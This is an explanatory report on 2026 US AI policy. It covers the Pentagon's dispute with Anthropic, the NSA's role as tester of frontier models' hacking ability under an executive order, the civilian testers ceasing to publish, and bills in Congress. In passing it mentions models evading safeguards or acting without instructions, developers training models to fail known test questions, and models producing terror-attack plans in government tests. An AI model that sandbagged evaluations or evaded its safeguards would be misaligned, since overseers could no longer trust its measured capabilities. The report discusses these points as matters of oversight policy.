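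Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", and thought the law was aimed at deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that the majority's reading could cover any company able to send software updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

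The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The Washington majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. The courts may have disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. A buyer might remove a product from its own systems over a contract dispute, but Hegseth's ban on unrelated business protected no military system and looks much more like a punishment. Lin, however, thought the formal label was retaliation as well as the ban.

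Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

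On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company's products were still "definitely supply chain risks". He said its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations, though he may have been describing its ordinary commercial terms.

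### What the other suppliers agreed to

By May 2026 the department had signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

OpenAI says it kept some limits. In July it published principles that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions" under its Pentagon contracts, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The first two sound almost identical to the limits for which Hegseth punished Anthropic. The difference may lie in the wording, since a limit that only repeats existing law still permits "any lawful use". Amodei told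 his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to tell whether he was right.

The department also wanted models trained on classified data. Until then, models could read classified documents to answer questions, but developers had not trained them on such material. In March a defence official described a plan to do so, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Developers would train a copy of a model in a secure data centre, using material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The department planned to try the method first on unclassified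 data, such as commercial satellite images.

This could weaken compartmentation, because a model trained on the secrets of many programmes might reveal one programme's secrets to someone cleared only for another. People outside the department would also find the model hard to test. The developer would still own the original model, but only the government would have the version that mattered most. In September officials described early use of "military-tuned" models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), though a developer can tune a model for soldiers without secret data.

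### The NSA's exception

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models even though it is part of the department that had banned the company. By spring it had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because it was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*.

In May The New York Times reported that the NSA was completing a new contract with Anthropic and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. The contract reportedly omitted the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the model from processing Americans' data. The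 White House reportedly hoped to use it as a template for contracts with other companies.

If the report is accurate, Anthropic got the NSA to accept a limit on surveillance at least as strict as the one Hegseth had rejected. The limit would be hard to apply literally, because an analyst often can't tell whether an intercepted file contains Americans' data before opening it. Enforcement would depend mainly on the NSA's own staff, unless the contract gave someone else the right to inspect.

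The arrangement also depended on the White House. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 24 June that parts of the NSA could no longer use the newer version. By then the agency was also becoming the government's tester of frontier models.

Anthropic's business elsewhere in government kept growing. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud. Some organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic did not publish how serious they were or how many had been fixed.

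### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, but nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If Anthropic may refuse a lawful use it disapproves of, so may a company whose owner dislikes an ally that America has promised to defend. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful uses. A commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do, and the idea of calling Anthropic for an exception probably didn't reassure the Pentagon.

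Anthropic's supporters reply that the law is out of date and that "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers say it does, as with the NSA's STELLARWIND programme. Agencies can already buy some commercial records about Americans without a warrant. Few people worried when combining those records into a file on every citizen would have taken a huge number of analysts, but AI could do it with far less labour. A supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have little ground to refuse to help.

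Those who filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI and Google stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so their employees' support is some evidence that the concern went beyond one company's interests. The people who make or operate a technology have sometimes been the last who could refuse to misuse it, so AI that replaces them might make a coup easier.

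A supplier's refusal is still a limited check. The company appoints itself to the role and can change its mind when it needs the money. It has the most influence before it signs a contract, because afterwards it may not be able to see what the customer does. But the refusal made the dispute public. If government employees had built Claude in a secret programme, they could have gone to prison for publishing the same objections.

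A supplier's refusal is less effective when it has competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and within about seven months of the label the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to them. Axios reported that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was building systems that let it swap one company's model for another's, including Chinese models if its operators wanted them. Anthropic got better terms from the NSA, which for the moment could not easily replace it.

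Several suppliers could still be a strong check on the military if most of them refused the same thing. OpenAI's published principles are a small sign that this might happen, but Henderson's warning is a reason to doubt it, because each company has now seen what happened to the first to refuse. If the military had only one supplier, that company could stop it with one refusal. This would give the company's executives an alarming amount of power and the government a strong reason to take the company over.

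### The Senate bill

Congress could settle the argument by writing the limits into law. A bill that senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward in October 2026 is mostly about other things. It is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and Vincent describes its main terms. The secretary of defence would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to:

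- tell the department how they protect their models and who has access to the weights;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them;
- report serious flaws or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is significant;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

Suppliers would also have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions. The Pentagon depends on a handful of private companies, so it has good reason to want these requirements. Gillibrand said it was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". But the duties would fall on the suppliers, who would report to the Pentagon. The requirements would not make the Pentagon tell the public how soldiers use the models, or forbid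 the uses that Anthropic refused to allow.

Legislators who want to know more about what the military is doing with a supplier's model can ask the company directly, but they may no longer be able to do so without the White House being told. A recent executive order requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

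## The NSA's role in judging frontier AI models since June 2026

In the summer of 2026 the NSA, which already used Anthropic's models, became the government's main judge of how dangerous such models are. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, put the agency's director in charge of deciding how good at hacking an AI model must be before the government takes a special interest in it.

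Anthropic's Mythos Preview set off an argument in Washington about who should test models that are good at hacking. In May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the agencies not to have early access, but he wanted Commerce involved too. That month Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the executive order hours before it was due, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he later signed allows the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in the earlier version, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

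### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a system: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had to consult NIST, which houses the government's civilian AI testers, but NIST was not one of the bodies in charge.

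Clause (a) requires a classified "benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and here the tasks measure hacking ability. Officials must also set a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a strict reading, this could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but most commentators think the director also decides which models pass it.

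Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they are not required to. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, took the clause to mean that the NSA's director decides when sharing is appropriate, although the text seems to leave that decision to all the agencies that run the benchmark.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to use the model early. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, although many news reports said they come before the public release. If the partners had the model for two months before the public release, the government could start work on it about three months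 before the public.

Clause (c) bars using the section to require a licence or approval for new models. A clause at the end of the order prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce it.

The testers can't use this order to stop a release, but the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions. A company deciding whether to volunteer for a test would have that episode in mind.

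### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company is building a model called Kestrel, which seems unusually good at breaking into networks. The company asks the government whether Kestrel is a "covered frontier model". Testers give it 20 secret hacking tasks, and it completes 14, which is above the secret threshold of 12. The NSA's director then designates it a covered frontier model. (The name and the numbers are invented.)

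The company presumably learns of the designation, since one purpose of the framework is to let it find out. It may not learn the figures of 14 and 12 or what the tasks were. It then agrees to give the government access, under rules on confidentiality and use, and the two sides choose a few banks and power companies to try Kestrel on their own systems. After these partners have tried it, the company releases Kestrel when it chooses.

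| Stage | What the developer sees | What Congress sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Results only "as appropriate" | Nothing, unless officials brief a committee | Nothing |
| Designation | Probably the label, but not necessarily the threshold | The same | Nothing, unless somebody announces it |
| Government access, up to 30 days | The agreed terms, but perhaps not how officials use the model | The same | Nothing, unless somebody announces it |
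| Early release to partners | Which partners it helped to choose | The same | Whatever the partners or the developer disclose |
| Public release | Its own product | The product | The product, without the government's findings |

The order contains no duty to report any of this to Congress, so a committee would have to know enough to ask.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that only part of this is voluntary. A company can decline to hand over its model, but it "can't decline the label", which comes from a test it can't see or contest. In practice, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so a company could avoid the label until release by refusing to help. After release, the agency could test the model much as any customer might. It is also unclear how much the label would hurt, because its main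 consequence under section 3 is an invitation to share the model.

One company, OpenAI, has described the process in public. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the experience "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

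### The civilian testers stop publishing

The Commerce Department already did similar work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had set up the center inside NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Its duties after the renaming included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

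CAISI inherited relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. It published some of its evaluations, including a September 2025 report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a May 2026 report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in June. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop while agencies put the order into effect. The White House had also made it take down the announcement about Google, Microsoft and Musk's company. The story, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally.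 They also said some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

On 26 June Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask for its role to shrink. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the agency and to publish "to the extent possible", because CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

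The reported order was about assessments of models, and NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has continued its other public work. *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), a web page revised in September 2026, still lists guidelines and standards among NIST's activities. In July, NIST launched a platform for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

In October, Scale AI also released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have innocent or harmful uses, which it had developed with the government's testers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered anyway. A month later, though, the Associated Press wrote more broadly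 that the testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

### A new name and no permanent director

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that this is confusing, because researchers use the term for a level of AI that does not yet exist.

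The centre's leaders, like its name, have changed repeatedly. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was still acting director in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

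The centre also has a small budget. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. By either figure, the United States, where most frontier models come from, spends far less than Britain on civilian tests of them.

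CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government restricted them in June, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior officials and advisers. Transformer also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several weaknesses in their latest models, but credited CAISI with none. These credits are a rough measure of CAISI's contribution, since it may have passed on findings that the companies didn't publish.

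In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, quotes an official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

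Supporters of the change think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible after the events of June, because good test results achieve little if nobody with power reads them. Critics worry that the White House could tone down findings that embarrass a company it favours or exaggerate those about a company it dislikes. Outsiders could have noticed such changes more easily when CAISSI was still publishing its reports.

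### The unpublished framework

The White House said officials had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The order had told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". Yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that, according to people familiar with the plans, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The administration says it did discuss the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, though the earlier talks may have been only general.

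According to the few details that have leaked, the White House told major developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models. This is odd, because a test before release would seem most useful for models that nobody can withdraw once their weights are published.

In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy and a lawsuit over the secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. So did a coalition from the left and right, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), which also noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that has not seen the rules can't easily decide whether to volunteer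 or how to design a model with the test in mind, while its largest competitors can.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA knows far more about hacking than most civilian agencies, and it can test models in places where outsiders can't go. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic and the intelligence agencies tried out Mythos on the government's own secure systems. Senator Mark Warner said in a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and gave the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, as his source. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them that fast. Either way, a civilian laboratory could hardly have run the test. (The public, meanwhile, has two rather different versions of the result and no report to settle which is right.)

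The agency also knows which attacks foreign governments can already carry out. Testers need secret intelligence like this to judge how much a model would help an attacker. Chinese or Russian hackers may have had an ability for years that academics consider new, and a model that looks unremarkable may supply the one skill a hostile group is missing.

A secret test is also harder to cheat. If the questions circulate widely, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model will then score well without having the skill the test was meant to measure. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests that models have never seen. A developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label might instead train its model to fail known questions.

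Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the arrangement may mainly be useful for giving the government a head start on new means of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist doubts that there is much of a safety test to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If he is right, the government would lose little by publishing the test, and doing so would stop people from assuming that "reviewed" means "safe".

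These arguments justify secret questions and secret intelligence. They do much less to justify a secret definition of a covered model or silence about the results. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could withhold whatever would help an attacker and publish the rest, and other testers do roughly that:

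- Scale kept DualChem's data away from models but published how they performed.
- The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. All four gave information that could help with a terrorist attack. Its November report left out the prompts, the recipes and which model had produced which plan, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.
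- Britain's AI Security Institute reported by early December that two versions of OpenAI's Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also passes on the caveats, including that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

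Americans who want a government assessment of how well an American model can hack therefore have to rely on Britain's. The NSA could publish a one-line result without revealing much about the test. Its defenders could argue that its tests are more realistic than Britain's, and publishing the details might therefore reveal more to an enemy.

### A tester that wants to use the models

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an intelligence conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to make good use of it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could range from using a company's ordinary service to testing an unreleased system. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part. He promised that people would always check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law.

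Current and former officials told The New York Times that the NSA was already using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

This gives the NSA mixed motives. If Kestrel could find hundreds of unknown flaws in a common operating system, the NSA could run the model during its 30 days and collect the flaws before any bank or hospital could. Once trusted partners had Kestrel, they would start finding and fixing the same flaws. That would protect the partners but close off ways into foreign networks, so the NSA would have a reason to prefer a long head start and a short list of partners.

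The order contains some protection against this. Access is subject to "appropriate" rules on how the government uses a model, and these could limit the NSA to testing it. But the rules are presumably in the framework, which outsiders can't read. The order also has the NSA help run a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate their search for flaws and distribute the fixes. That would reduce the danger if the NSA reported everything it found, but it has never done so.

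The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on honest mistakes. The NSA's director both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch an error. A badly designed benchmark task might put a harmless model over the threshold or leave a dangerous one under it, and the developer would have trouble proving either. NIST once accepted a faulty random-number generator from the NSA because NIST had too few experts to challenge the advice, and CAISSI would now struggle to challenge the agency on AI.

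The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the benchmark. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The public would not get any results, and the centres depend on the same department that houses the NSA, but a second group of specialists would at least check the benchmark.

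The arrangement is also narrow, since the order's benchmark covers only hacking, while CAISI's work included biological and chemical dangers. The government may be testing for these elsewhere in secret, but because the civilian reports have been halted, nobody outside government can tell how thoroughly.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The other two run the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members.

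The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, which puts the deadline in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The members will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. Officials now get this information only if a company chooses to share it.

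At its first meeting, in mid-October, the task force asked the president's science advisers to study risks in three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other research with dangerous uses, and control of the models. This agenda is much wider than the NSA's benchmark, and the task force is supposed to consult consumers and religious groups as well as companies. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports Clayton's view that the meeting went well.

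But intelligence and defence officials have a large share of the seats, and all the members who hold government office answer to the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and Michael showed that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of privacy and civil rights. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for a law.

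### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would make the reviews compulsory. The American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. The trade publication MeriTalk describes its terms, which differ from the order's in several ways:

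| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Dangers reviewed | Hacking | Hacking, and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Time allowed | Up to 30 days, before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with a possible 30 more, before deployment |
| Also covers major changes to a released model | Not specified | Yes |
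| Effect of the findings | Cannot block a release | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment |

The bill would turn the NSA from an adviser into something close to a licensing authority. Gottheimer argues that outside testing companies can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. A compulsory review would also treat all the leading developers alike, so a careful company wouldn't fall behind a careless one by volunteering for one.

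If the government fails to finish its review in time, the developer may release the model anyway. This stops officials from blocking a release by doing nothing, but it also means that an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. The reviews could be a heavy burden on both the government and developers. A company that made a major change every two months might have a model under review almost continuously.

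The change would make the NSA's conflicting interests more serious, because the agency would be entitled to every covered model and to information on how its developer had trained and tested it. But people can usually read and object to draft regulations, so the definition of a covered model might become public. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

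Other legislators would rather strengthen CAISI, the civilian testing centre. A draft bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A smaller bill would raise its funding to $20 million. CAISI currently exists only by executive action, so a president could close it or move its staff without asking Congress.

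None of these proposals had become law by the end of November, and any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Gottheimer has said he wants to get AI legislation through the House and find partners for it in the Senate. But Trump would have to sign it, and he cancelled his own order in May because he thought it might slow the companies down.
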